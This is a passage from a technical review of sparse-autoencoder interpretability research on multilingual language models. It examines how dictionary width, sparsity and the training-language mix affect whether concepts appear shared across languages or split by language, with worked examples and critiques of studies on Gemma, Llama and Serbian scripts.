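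A good $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ would not show whether the latents for a particular concept merge separate features. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has more than 500 million pairs, and latents for five language variants of "bridge" form only ten of them. The latents in those ten pairs might also be similar because the model's own directions for "bridge" are similar, which would not be a fault.

### Hedging against absorption in Matryoshka SAEs

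The early groups in a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow dictionaries, so Chanin and colleagues conclude that the design reduces absorption but increases hedging.

For a general feature and a more specific one, hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder vector, and absorption subtracts some. Because these errors are opposite, Chanin and colleagues tried to balance them by weighting the loss of the early groups by $\beta$. In a test with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, the errors almost cancelled at $\beta = 0.25$.

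When the specific features occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the general feature's cases, no single weight worked for all three. At the best compromise, about 0.17, the general latent still contained a little of the most common specific feature and was partly suppressed by the rarest. In a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B with five groups, making each group's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger group improved several measures, but not all, over both the standard Matryoshka design and an ordinary SAE.

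Some languages also appear much more often than others in the training data. If a dictionary had latents for "plural in English" and "plural in Serbian", the same compromise could make the general plural latent fire a little too strongly in English and too weakly in Serbian. No study seems to have tested this. A dictionary trained on very little Serbian might not have the Serbian latent at all.

### A concept that occurs mostly in English

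Hedging could also tie a concept to English directly. The following example is an inference from the results above, with invented numbers.

Suppose half of the dictionary's training text is English, but 90% of its mentions of baseball are in English. The model represents baseball with a unit vector $c$ in every language and adds a perpendicular unit vector $e$ on all English text. The dictionary has a latent for baseball but none for English.

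The decoder bias can supply the average amount of English, $0.5e$. Chanin and colleagues found that the bias took up the missing feature this way in their test with independent features. When the text mentions baseball, the latent then has to reconstruct $c + 0.5e$ in English and $c - 0.5e$ in other languages. Because most mentions of baseball are in English, the direction with the lowest average error is tilted about 23 degrees from $c$ towards $e$.

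| | Latent along $c$ | Latent with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in English | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Activation in other languages | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Squared error in English | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Squared error in other languages | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Average squared error | 0.25 | 0.08 |

If the latent's threshold were 0.8, it would fire on every mention of baseball in English and on none in any other language, even though the model represents baseball identically in all of them. With a threshold of 0.5, it would fire on every mention in every language and get a perfect entropy score, but its activations would still be weaker outside English.

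The latent tilts because English makes up a larger share of the baseball text than of the rest. If 90% of all the text were English, the bias would supply $0.9e$ and the latent would not tilt. The latent for a concept that is rarer in English than in other languages would tilt the other way.

English is so common that even a small dictionary would probably have a latent for it. A low L0 could still cause a similar tilt if the English latent often failed to fire on mentions of baseball. A small dictionary could also cause one if it had no latent for a rarer direction that occurs with English, such as one for American sports reporting. Karne's finding that latents miss the same meaning more often in Serbian than in English would fit this account, but the study did not isolate hedging from other causes.

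### Two languages that have to share a latent

Suppose the model has separate directions for "bridge" in French and Korean, with a cosine similarity of $\rho$, and they have to share a latent, like the three plural directions in the earlier example of false sharing. The latent midway between them fails to capture a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of each direction's squared length, which is 10% if $\rho$ is 0.8 and 35% if it is 0.3.

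The French and Korean variants merge because their directions overlap. They almost never occur on the same token, so their co-occurrence doesn't benefit a latent, and the merging is not quite hedging as Chanin and colleagues define it.

The closest tested case is in *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that map images and captions into the same space. For 65 kinds of object, the image and text directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.49, so a single latent for both would miss about a quarter of each. Lee and colleagues prove that, when data is very sparse and only one latent is active at a time, a large enough dictionary gives each direction its own latent, while a smaller one has to group them. In their experiments on artificial data, a dictionary trained on both kinds of input merged matching directions that were close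 but not identical.

Which features a small dictionary merges depends on the angles between their directions, not on their meaning. It could merge French "bridge" with Korean "bridge", or with French "tunnel" if that direction is closer. Having too few latents can therefore produce latents that look language-specific as well as latents that look shared across languages.

### What varying width and L0 can show

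Neither the narrowest nor the widest dictionary is a neutral reference, because a narrow one may merge directions that the model keeps separate, and a wide one may split a direction that the model uses as a whole. Researchers can train dictionaries at several widths and L0 values, but most patterns in the results have more than one explanation. The table applies the findings above, and those on splitting, to languages.

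| Pattern for one concept | It could mean | But it could also mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shared latent in narrow dictionaries, per-language variants in wide ones | The wide dictionaries split one model feature | The narrow dictionaries merged several |
| Variants at low L0, a shared latent at higher L0 | The low L0 caused the split | The higher L0 makes a latent fire too broadly |
| Shared latent at low L0, variants at higher L0 | The low L0 caused blending | The higher L0 is itself too high and distorts the latents |
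| Shared latent at every setting | The model has one direction | The model has several that are too close for any of these dictionaries to separate |

The first row matters most because comparing widths alone gives the same result in both cases. Varying L0 as well can help tell them apart. If raising L0 in a wide dictionary brings back a shared latent alongside the variants, as it did with the general prefix latents of Peng and colleagues, a split is the more likely explanation.

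The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. *Sparse but Wrong* found that with only 25 latents for 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to 7.6, and some hedging remained even there. Comparing a narrow and a wide dictionary at the same L0 may therefore use a setting that suits only one of them, so it is better to vary L0 at each width.

How much the settings matter depends on the claim. Karne's pattern of overlaps held when L0 changed, as well as when the width changed. A count of latents can be far less stable. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for latents involved in translation in Gemma 3 4B, using public dictionaries of about 16,000 latents. In preliminary tests, only four latents from the small-L0 version passed the consistency filter, about a tenth as many as from the large-L0 version.

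A sweep over dictionary sizes and sparsity settings can show that a claim depends on those settings, which is reason enough to withdraw a claim based on one dictionary. If the result is the same across the sweep, the settings tested are unlikely to be its cause. But the dictionaries may all have been trained on the same text, and a bias in that text would affect them all.

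## How the languages in the dictionary's training data change the result

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. A concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text mattered most in whether it got a latent. For a concept that occurs in many languages, that frequency depends on which languages the text contains. Researchers choose this text, and its mix of languages can differ greatly from the mix the model learned from.

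### How often a concept must occur

Templeton and colleagues tested four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. Each category had 100 to 200 concepts with unambiguous one-word names. To look for a concept's latent, they ran a short prompt that ended with the concept, took the five most active latents on the last token and had Claude describe them. A person then judged whether any description identified the concept. They also counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the dictionary's training data.

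Common concepts almost always had a latent and very rare ones almost never did. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of a latent at a frequency slightly below

$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{M_{\text{alive}}}$$

where $M_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of latents that still fire. That is about 1 million for the smallest dictionary, 2.7 million for the middle one and 12 million for the largest. A concept that occurs once in five million tokens would therefore probably have a latent in the largest dictionary only.

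The dictionaries' training text was very similar to Claude's own, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the dictionaries' text or in Claude's is the one that matters. A concept might lack a latent because it was rare in the dictionary's training text, or because the model learned it poorly.

Information can also be present without a latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, just as latents for bridges and for Serbian could together represent "bridge in Serbian".

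### One concept in two language mixes

Suppose a concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens in each of five languages. The frequency of a per-language variant is then that language's share of the training text divided by 100,000. The table compares text that is 90% English and 2.5% each of the other four languages with text split equally among all five. The last three rows use the earlier five-language illustration, in which the language-specific part of each activation is half as large as the common part.

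| | 90% English | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the concept in all languages | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Frequency of the English variant | 1 in 111,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Frequency of each other variant | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Left unexplained by one shared latent, in English | 0.1% | 16% |
| Left unexplained in each other language | 33% | 16% |
| Left unexplained on average | 3.5% | 16% |

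In a dictionary with two million live latents, each of the five variants is frequent enough to get its own latent if the languages have equal shares of the training data. If 90% of the data is English, only the English variant is frequent enough, and the other four languages would have to share a latent, either with English or with one another. The same model could therefore have five per-language latents in a dictionary trained on balanced text and one shared latent in a dictionary trained mostly on English.

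The result also depends on dictionary size. With 200,000 live latents, the English-heavy dictionary could already have a latent for the English variant, while the balanced one would have room only for a latent covering the whole concept. With five million, all the variants are frequent enough to get their own latents in both dictionaries.

Sufficient frequency makes a split possible, but the split must also reduce the loss. With 90% English, the best single latent tilts towards English and reconstructs it almost perfectly. It fits the other languages badly, but they make up so little of the text that splitting the latent would remove only 3.5% of the error on average, compared with 16% when all languages have equal shares. The tilted latent still fires in every language, at $1.12s$ in English and $0.91s$ elsewhere, so its entropy score could be perfect.

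In this example, training the dictionary on multilingual text makes the shared concept more likely to split, even though such text might seem necessary to reveal shared concepts.

A dictionary trained mostly on English may use the latents it saves for finer distinctions within English. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that an SAE can slightly lower its loss by covering a single circular feature with many narrow latents, and suggests that this may leave fewer latents for rarer features. If so, a common English concept could take up several latents while its Serbian variant has none.

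### English-only and 21-language dictionaries for the same models

Researchers can test how a dictionary's training languages change the result by training two dictionaries on the same model with text in different languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (Al Ghussin et al., 2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, training one set of JumpReLU dictionaries on English Wikipedia and another on equal shares of Wikipedia text in 21 languages. Both sets use the same architecture and training settings.

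They then used the dictionaries to control the output language. They subtracted each latent's mean activation in the other languages from its mean in the target language, much like the monolinguality score, and added a multiple of this difference while the model was running. A typical prompt was a request in Chinese to translate an English sentence, and they tried to make the model answer in Russian instead.

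The table gives results at the layers picked by the selection rule. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of outputs in the intended language, and the second is COMET, an automatic score for translation quality. The public dictionaries are Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama.

| Model and layer | 21 languages | English only | Public dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
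| Gemma, layer 14 | 54.4 / 73.6 | 52.2 / 73.2 | 45.0 / 61.8 |
| Gemma, layer 23 | 24.3 / 58.2 | 21.7 / 55.3 | 25.3 / 44.2 |
| Llama, layer 13 | 58.2 / 66.3 | 62.1 / 60.4 | 0.5 / 9.7 |
| Llama, layer 15 | 57.0 / 73.3 | 60.9 / 71.6 | 0.1 / 2.7 |

Multilingual training improved steering slightly at both layers in Gemma and had mixed effects on translation and summarisation in Llama, although Al Ghussin and colleagues conclude that it gives consistently better steering. In Llama, the multilingual dictionaries gave better translations, while the English-only ones produced the intended language more often. For summarisation at layer 15, the English-only dictionary produced the intended language in 44% of cases and the multilingual one in 30%, but the multilingual summaries were closer in meaning to the reference summaries.

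Other differences between dictionaries mattered far more than the language mix. In layer 6 of Gemma, Gemma Scope produced the intended language in 74% of translations, but the two new dictionaries almost never did.

The English-only dictionaries could steer a model into Russian and Chinese about as well as the multilingual ones, even though their training data contained no text in these languages apart from whatever names and quotations appear in English Wikipedia.

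### Why steering cannot detect a split

Steering quality says little about whether concepts split by language. Al Ghussin and colleagues add the steering vector to the latent activations, decode the result and then add back the original reconstruction error. Because the decoder is linear, the steered activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \left( \bar{x}_{L} - \bar{x}_{\text{other}} \right)$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and $\bar{x}_{L}$ and $\bar{x}_{\text{other}}$ are the dictionary's average *reconstructions* of text in the target language and in the other languages. The individual latents have dropped out. Two dictionaries with the same reconstructions would steer the model identically, even if one had a single latent for each concept and the other had 21.

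Steering experiments of this kind therefore could not distinguish between the two exact solutions in the five-language illustration. The better translations in Llama suggest that multilingual training improves the reconstruction of differences between languages, which is useful but separate from the question of splitting.

### How much text the dictionaries saw

Al Ghussin and colleagues selected 2.1 billion tokens for each set of dictionaries but trained each dictionary on about 123 million, or 6% of the selected text. This total follows from 30,000 training steps of 4,096 tokens each, and it also appears in an appendix to the paper.

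The multilingual dictionaries were trained on equal shares of 21 languages, about 5.9 million tokens per language. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would have appeared about 59 times in their French data, compared with about 1,230 times in the English-only dictionaries' data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that good reconstruction takes much less data than researchers often use, but that latents become more reproducible with more data. So 123 million tokens may be enough to compare steering but too few to establish which latents this kind of dictionary would converge on.

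The dictionaries are also small; those for Llama have about 33,000 latents. If the relation between frequency and dictionary size holds at this scale, a per-language variant of a concept would have to occur about once in 1,600 tokens of its own language to have a 50% chance of getting its own latent. Few concepts are that common, so most could not split 21 ways, however the model represents them.

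### What multilinguality and separability measure

Al Ghussin and colleagues also give each layer two scores, based on the same kind of difference between a language and all the others. Let $v_i$ be the difference vector for language $i$. They compute the correlation between every pair of these vectors and take the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ of the resulting matrix for $N$ languages. The scores are

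$$f = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}, \qquad s = 1 - f$$

They call $f$ *multilinguality*, because it measures how well a single direction accounts for all the vectors, and $s$ *separability*. They predict that steering works best where both are about 0.5. In the models' own activations, both are near that value around layers 14 and 23 in Gemma and layer 15 in Llama, and steering worked well there.

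The name "multilinguality" is misleading to anyone looking for shared concepts. Each $v_i$ compares one language with the rest, so the vectors, weighted by the amount of text in each language, sum to zero and can't all point the same way. A high score therefore means that the languages lie along one axis, with some at each end.

If a model has only two languages, their difference vectors are exact opposites, so $f$ is 1 and $s$ is 0, even if the model represents nothing in the same way in both languages. With 21 languages that are all equally far apart, $f$ is only 0.05. But if 20 of the 21 are indistinguishable from each other and the last one differs, $f$ is 1 again.

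This last case may be relevant to Llama Scope, which had very low separability in every layer, lower than that of the model's own activations. A dictionary would give this result if it distinguished English from the other languages but hardly distinguished those languages from one another. It would also give this result if one latent had far larger activations than all the rest, because that latent would dominate every correlation.

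Llama Scope was also nearly useless for steering. Al Ghussin and colleagues think its English-skewed training text and its architecture both caused this. The training text alone can't explain it, because their own English-only dictionaries steered the same model well. Steering strength might also have contributed, since they used one fixed value for all the Llama dictionaries.

Like the monolinguality score, both scores average over all the text in a language, so they mostly reflect latents that fire often, and they would hardly change if rarer concepts split.

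### Changing the model's languages instead

Harrasse and colleagues did the reverse experiment. They trained their own language models on different mixes of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and used balanced text for the dictionaries. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of a model's training text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. The larger models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. All of them used a tokeniser trained on equal amounts of each language, so tokenisation could not explain differences in results between the mixes.

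The dictionaries were cross-layer transcoders. Harrasse and colleagues measured the normalised entropy of each latent's firing across the five languages, mostly using the 100 sequences that activated it most strongly. They then averaged the entropy within each layer, giving more weight to latents that fire often. In the 12-layer models, the average was fairly low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the end. The same pattern appeared with every mix and in transcoders for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, but in much smaller four-layer models the entropy was similar throughout.

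They also trained a 12-layer model without English, on equal amounts of the other four languages. The entropy followed the same curve and peaked in layers 5 and 6. So latents in the middle layers can fire across languages without English or any dominant language in the training data.

The dictionaries were trained on equal amounts of text in all five languages, so variants in each language had the same chance of being learned. This makes the result more convincing. If the dictionaries had also been trained mostly on English, one could argue that they had too little French or Arabic text to learn per-language variants.

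That chance may still have been small, because Harrasse and colleagues didn't vary the width of the transcoders. The transcoders for their own models had 24,576 latents per layer, and those for Llama had fewer relative to the size of the model because of limited memory. By the frequency rule, a variant in one of five equally common languages would need to occur about once in 4,900 tokens of that language to get its own latent. Less common concepts might look shared only because there were too few latents to split them. This could raise the peak of the curve, but it can't explain the whole curve, since the early and late layers had the same number of latents and lower entropy.

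Harrasse and colleagues noticed something similar in the earliest layers, where many latents respond mainly to a single token but also fire on unrelated tokens in other languages. They attribute this to the limited number of latents. These unrelated activations are one reason they preferred to measure entropy on the strongest examples, because measuring it across all examples would make these latents look more multilingual than they are.

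One set of their figures is hard to interpret. They report that 77% to 84% of the latents specific to other languages are also specific to English, and that this share rises with the amount of English in the model's training text. But they define a latent as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A latent could meet this condition for two languages only if each accounted for exactly half of the sequences, so the overlap should be close to zero. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the figures are not good evidence of convergence on English.

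### Why common languages had fewer latents of their own

On a simple view of frequency, the languages with the most training text should have the most latents of their own. Andrylie and colleagues found the opposite. The dictionaries they used for Llama 3.2 1B, which EleutherAI had published, learned from a collection of web documents in five languages:

| Language | Share of documents |
|---|---|
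| English | 74.0% |
| German | 8.3% |
| Spanish | 7.2% |
| French | 6.8% |
| Italian | 3.7% |

All five languages had fewer language-specific latents than the other ten in the study. German had 13, while Russian had 26. The Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B were trained mainly on English text, and English also had the fewest language-specific latents of all 15 languages in those dictionaries.

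Kinship between languages does not seem enough to explain this. A latent that fires often in both Spanish and Italian counts as shared, so closely related languages should have fewer latents of their own. But Portuguese is also closely related to Spanish, and it was among the languages with more.

A better explanation is how SAE-LAPE counts latents. It includes only those that fire on more than 10% of a language's tokens, and Andrylie and colleagues suggest that English latents may be too specific to fire that often. Suppose a dictionary has one Russian latent that fires on 60% of Russian tokens, and ten English latents for different kinds of text that each fire on 6% of English tokens. The count would be one for Russian and none for English. Even some of the English latents that passed the filters were quite specialised. In layer 15, one responded to conversation and storytelling and another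 to formal or factual writing.

If this is right, a more frequent language does get more latents, but splitting makes them too narrow to be counted. The decoder bias could reduce the English count further. When three quarters of the training text is English, the bias can supply much of what is typical of English text, which makes a latent that marks the language less necessary.

The model could also be the cause. Harrasse and colleagues found that dominant languages had fewer high-frequency latents than others, even though their transcoders learned from balanced text. They suggest that a model may treat English as its default output language and need fewer explicit signals for it. Andrylie and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, because English dominated the training text of both the model and the dictionaries.

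The dictionaries of Al Ghussin and colleagues could help identify the cause, since they are public and differ only in their training text. If the cause is how often a language appears in that text, English should have more broad latents in the 21-language dictionaries than in the English-only ones. If the cause is in the model, English should have few in both. Andrylie and colleagues recommend training dictionaries on equal amounts of each language so that they learn language-specific concepts more evenly, and this comparison would show whether that approach works.

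### Which combinations researchers have tested

| Model's training text | Dictionary's training text | What the researchers measured | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B) | English only, or 21 languages equally | Steering and separability | Al Ghussin and colleagues |
| 0%, 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English | Balanced | Entropy by layer | Harrasse and colleagues |
| Fixed (Llama 3.2 1B) | 74% English, with four other languages | Number of frequent language-specific latents | Andrylie and colleagues |
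| Fixed (Claude 3 Sonnet) | Very similar to the model's | Whether a concept has a latent | Templeton and colleagues |

None of these studies varied both mixes, and none counted how many latents the same concept has in dictionaries trained on different languages. Such a count would be the most direct test of whether the training text causes concepts to split.

Harrasse and colleagues' models are well suited to separating the effect of the dictionary's training text from that of the model. Researchers could train both an English-heavy and a balanced dictionary on each of two models, the 90% English one and the balanced one. If a concept has one latent in the English-heavy dictionaries and several in the balanced ones, whichever model they come from, the dictionary's text caused the split. If the number of latents depends on the model instead, that is much better evidence about the model. Researchers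 would need to train dictionaries of several widths, because the effect of the language mix can reverse between a small dictionary and a larger one.

Each combination would also need more than one random seed, because Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries vary a lot with the seed alone. The comparison could then test whether an English-heavy dictionary and a balanced one disagree more than two dictionaries trained on the same mix with different seeds.

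*FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes training dictionaries without an outside dataset. That would remove one source of bias, but the training text would still contain some mix of languages, and some languages could still be too rare to get their own latents.

Most findings about multilingual latents so far come from dictionaries trained largely on English, including Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, the EleutherAI dictionaries and those of Brinkmann and colleagues. In these, a latent that fires in 20 languages may reflect a concept the model shares across them, or a lack of training text in the other 19. Studies that use newer collections, such as Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models or the public dictionaries for Qwen, should therefore report how much of the dictionary's training text is in each language, along with the dictionary's width and L0.

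## Tests that keep meaning fixed and change language or script

A latent for baseball will fire far more often in a sample of English web pages than Serbian ones, even if it detects baseball perfectly in both languages, because people write about baseball mostly in English. Parallel text, which has the same sentences in every language, removes this difference in topic.

Parallel sentences still differ in more than language. An English sentence and its Russian translation use different alphabets, and a tokeniser cuts them into different pieces. If a latent fires on only one of them, the cause could be the language, the script or the tokens.

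### Script and tokenisation as rival explanations

*Tokenisation* can distort comparisons between languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes that the same content can take very different numbers of tokens in different languages, even with the same tokenisation algorithm. In Karne's study of Serbian's two scripts, the average sentence had 26 tokens in English and 45 in Serbian Cyrillic. A latent that fires exactly once per sentence would then fire on 3.8% of English tokens and 2.2% of Serbian ones. Scores based on firing rates per token would make it look more responsive to English.

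The tokeniser also affects the model itself. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models of one billion parameters, each on a single language (English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese) or on English paired with one of the others. Their tokenisers all had 64,000 tokens but divided them among 419, 20, five or two languages. To measure how similarly a model represents translations, they counted how often a sentence's true translation was its closest match. In the English–German models, this share first reached 90% in layer 13 with the 419-language tokeniser and in layer 10 with the two-language one.

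A dictionary for layer 11 might therefore contain more per-language latents with the first tokeniser than with the second. The model really would separate English from German, but because of the tokeniser rather than any deeper difference between the languages.

Script is harder to isolate. von Rad and colleagues also tested whether adding English to the training text helped a model predict the other language. It helped French most, made little difference to German and harmed Arabic and Chinese, whichever tokeniser they used. So the tokeniser probably doesn't explain the difference. Script might, but Arabic and Chinese also differ from English in many other ways, and the experiment can't separate their effects from that of script.

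Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Converting one to the other is mechanical (*kuće* becomes *куће*) and doesn't change the language, wording or meaning.

### Four comparisons on 300 sentences

Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each English sentence and translated the paraphrase into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian ones and 71% of the Serbian ones, and corrected the rest. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length.

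Karne ran all the texts through Gemma 3 27B and compared the sets of latents active on the final token, using a dictionary of 16,384 latents for each of the 62 layers. The table gives the mean Jaccard overlap across layers. The last column converts this overlap to a number of latents, assuming 22 are active on each text.

| What changes | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Latents in common |
|---|---|---|---|
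| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English original and paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and the meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

Changing the script of a Serbian sentence had less effect than rewording an English one. The last two rows are the best evidence of sharing across languages, because an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase share far more latents than unrelated sentences do, despite having little in common except their meaning.

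A translation can't keep the original wording, so the realistic ceiling for overlap between languages is closer to 0.63 than to 1. By that standard, 0.50 for Serbian and Russian is high, but the two languages are closely related and share many similar words, which may explain some of the overlap. The English–Russian figure is a better guide to more distant languages, though English and Russian are both Indo-European.

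The overlap also depended on depth. It peaked at 0.57 between English and Russian in the lower-middle layers and then declined, while the overlap between the two Serbian scripts stayed high until it dropped sharply near the output. This would be expected if the last layers prepare the next token, which has to be in a particular language and script.

These figures are probably higher at the final token than they would be elsewhere in the sentence, because sentences of this kind usually end in a full stop, so the final token is often the same in every version. The unrelated sentences usually share the full stop too, so it can't explain the gap between 0.39 and 0.13. But an overlap of 0.73 at the end of a sentence doesn't mean that the overlap between *kuće* and *куће* is also 0.73.

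Karne also checked whether tokenisation could explain the differences between scripts. Pairs with a larger difference in token count had slightly lower overlap, but token count explained only about 3% of the variation. This supports the claim that a few extra tokens make little difference, but not Karne's broader conclusion that tokenisation is not a meaningful driver. Nearly every word has different tokens in the two scripts, so there were no pairs with matching tokens to compare against.

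### What a wider dictionary changes

Karne found that the four comparisons ranked in the same order in the dictionaries of about 262,000 latents, at a higher L0, and in Llama 3.1 8B with its Llama Scope dictionaries. The sizes of the overlaps did change. For a change of script, the overlap was 0.48 in Llama and 0.73 in Gemma.

Karne attributes the lower overlaps in the wider Gemma dictionaries to sparser activation. This explanation is incomplete, because sparser activation doesn't lower the overlap by itself. Suppose two texts each have 20 active latents in a narrow dictionary and share 12 of them, and each have 15 in a wide dictionary and share 9. The overlap is 0.43 in both dictionaries. It falls only if the texts lose shared latents at a higher rate than others, as happens when an English and a Russian variant replace one shared latent.

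Splitting can even make activation sparser. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a dictionary may combine two independent features so that one latent fires instead of two. If a latent for "bridge in Russian" replaces separate latents for "bridge" and "Russian", a Russian sentence about a bridge activates fewer latents and no longer shares the "bridge" latent with its English translation.

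Because the overlap between English paraphrases fell too, latents may also have split by topic or phrasing. Karne describes the drop as uniform, but a uniform drop doesn't rule out additional splitting by language, because pairs with less overlap to begin with lose a larger share of their shared latents. If both overlaps fell by 0.10 with 22 latents still active per text, English paraphrases would lose about a tenth of their shared latents and the English–Russian pairs about a fifth.

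Researchers could test the sparsity explanation by keeping only the narrow dictionary's most active latents for each text, matching the number active in the wide dictionary. If the overlap fell just as far as it does in the wide dictionary, sparsity could explain the drop without splitting.

A more direct test would take each latent in the narrow dictionary that fires on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence, and find its counterparts in the wide dictionary. The latent has split by language if the two versions activate different counterparts, but not if the same counterpart fires on both.

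Leask and colleagues' stitching method could supply the candidates. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proposes a more flexible match that can divide a latent's weight among several counterparts. The match depends on the input text, so researchers could compute it separately for the English and Russian versions and see whether the weight goes to different latents.

### Latents that fire in English and Russian but miss Serbian

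Two texts can share many latents even if each individual latent is unreliable. To test individual latents, Karne selected those that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence and had a label describing content, such as "Olympic athletes". The labels come from the public website Neuronpedia, where a language model writes them from the examples that activate each latent most strongly.

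Such a latent should also fire on the other versions of the same sentence. The miss rate is the percentage of latent–sentence pairs in which it doesn't.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Serbian average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 21.0% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 21.5% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 24.1% |
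| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 30.1% |

In layer 53, the latents failed to fire on Serbian sentences four times as often as on English paraphrases and about twice as often as on Russian sentences. For example, the "Olympic athletes" latent fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Rewording the Serbian changed the rates by only one to three percentage points. The latents did not fire 77% to 96% of the time on unrelated sentences, so they respond to something about the sentence.

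Gemma 3 12B gave similar results. The gap was much larger in Gemma 3 1B, where the miss rates in layer 22 were 53.8% for Serbian and 5.9% for English paraphrases.

The difference between the two Serbian scripts is the most reliable of these findings. It was negligible in layer 16, but by layer 53 the latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. The sentences are identical apart from script, and Karne didn't use either version to select the latents. If anything, selecting latents that fire in Russian should have favoured Cyrillic.

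Karne suggests that the latents are less reliable on forms that were rare in training. In Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text, roughly 40% to 45% of pages are in English, 6% to 7% in Russian and less than 0.3% in Serbian. An estimated 70% of Serbian text is in Latin letters and 30% in Cyrillic. The miss rates rise as these shares fall.

The model's training text or the dictionary's could cause this, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Absorption is a less likely explanation, since it should cause the most gaps in common languages. Tokenisation remains a possible explanation, because the Cyrillic versions have about 15% more tokens than the Latin ones, and Karne compared token counts with the overlap between sets but not with the miss rates.

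### How much the miss rates can establish

Every latent in the sample fired in both English and Russian. If the dictionary had split a concept into an English variant and a Russian one, neither would be in the sample. The miss rates therefore describe only latents shared between the two languages, and do not measure how many concepts lack a shared latent.

The selection also favours English and Russian over Serbian. When a latent is close to its threshold on a sentence, small differences in wording can decide whether it fires. Karne counts such a latent only if it fired on the English original and the Russian paraphrase, which gives an advantage to the other English and Russian versions because they are rewordings of these. The Serbian versions have no such advantage, so Karne treats the gap between languages as an upper bound.

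Researchers could test how much the selection matters by rotating the languages. For example, they could choose latents that fire in English and Serbian, then measure how often they miss Russian. If that rate were also about 30% in layer 53, selection would be enough to explain the Serbian result.

A miss also means only that the latent did not fire on the *final* token. One latent with the label "mice" missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence that begins "We now have 4-month-old mice" and ends "he added". It may well have fired on the Serbian word for mice but not on the final token. This could happen more often in Serbian because there are more tokens between the word and the end of the sentence. Checking whether the latent fires anywhere in the sentence would settle cases like this.

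None of the checks on dictionary width, L0 and Llama Scope covered the miss rates, which could rise or fall in a wider dictionary. They could rise because more latents might fail to fire in Serbian. But if many latents split between English and Russian, they would drop out of the sample, and the remaining latents might be the most reliable ones. The miss rate could then fall even though fewer concepts had a shared latent. A study of several widths would therefore need to report how many latents qualify as well as how often they miss.

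The labels also make missed cases hard to interpret. Karne inspected 60 of them by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the latent's strongest examples, but only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept, even partly. For instance, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Cyrillic version. That miss is hardly a failure to recognise emergency preparedness.

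The true miss rate is unknown, because Karne checked only the misses and was the only annotator. Multiplying the reported rate by 58% would be wrong, because the labelled concept may also be absent from sentences on which the latent fired. For every 100 latent–sentence pairs in layer 53, 30 are misses, and about 17 of those contain the concept. If all 70 successes contain it as well, the corrected miss rate is 17 out of 87, or 20%. If only 58% of the successes contain it, the rate is still 30%.

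The evidence supports only the narrower claim that some latents fire on a sentence in English and Russian but not at the end of the same sentence in Serbian. In deeper layers, this happens more often when the Serbian is in Cyrillic. The cause could be the model, the dictionary or the way the signal fades over a sentence.

### Why romanised text seems to give the opposite result

Karne's earlier, smaller study, *One Language, Two Scripts*, also compared the two Serbian scripts, using 30 sentences, five Gemma 3 models and dictionaries of about 65,000 latents. On average, the same sentence in the two scripts had an overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, the figures were 0.50 and about 0.42, so most of the overlap was not specific to the sentence. In the 27-billion-parameter model, they were 0.65 and 0.21.

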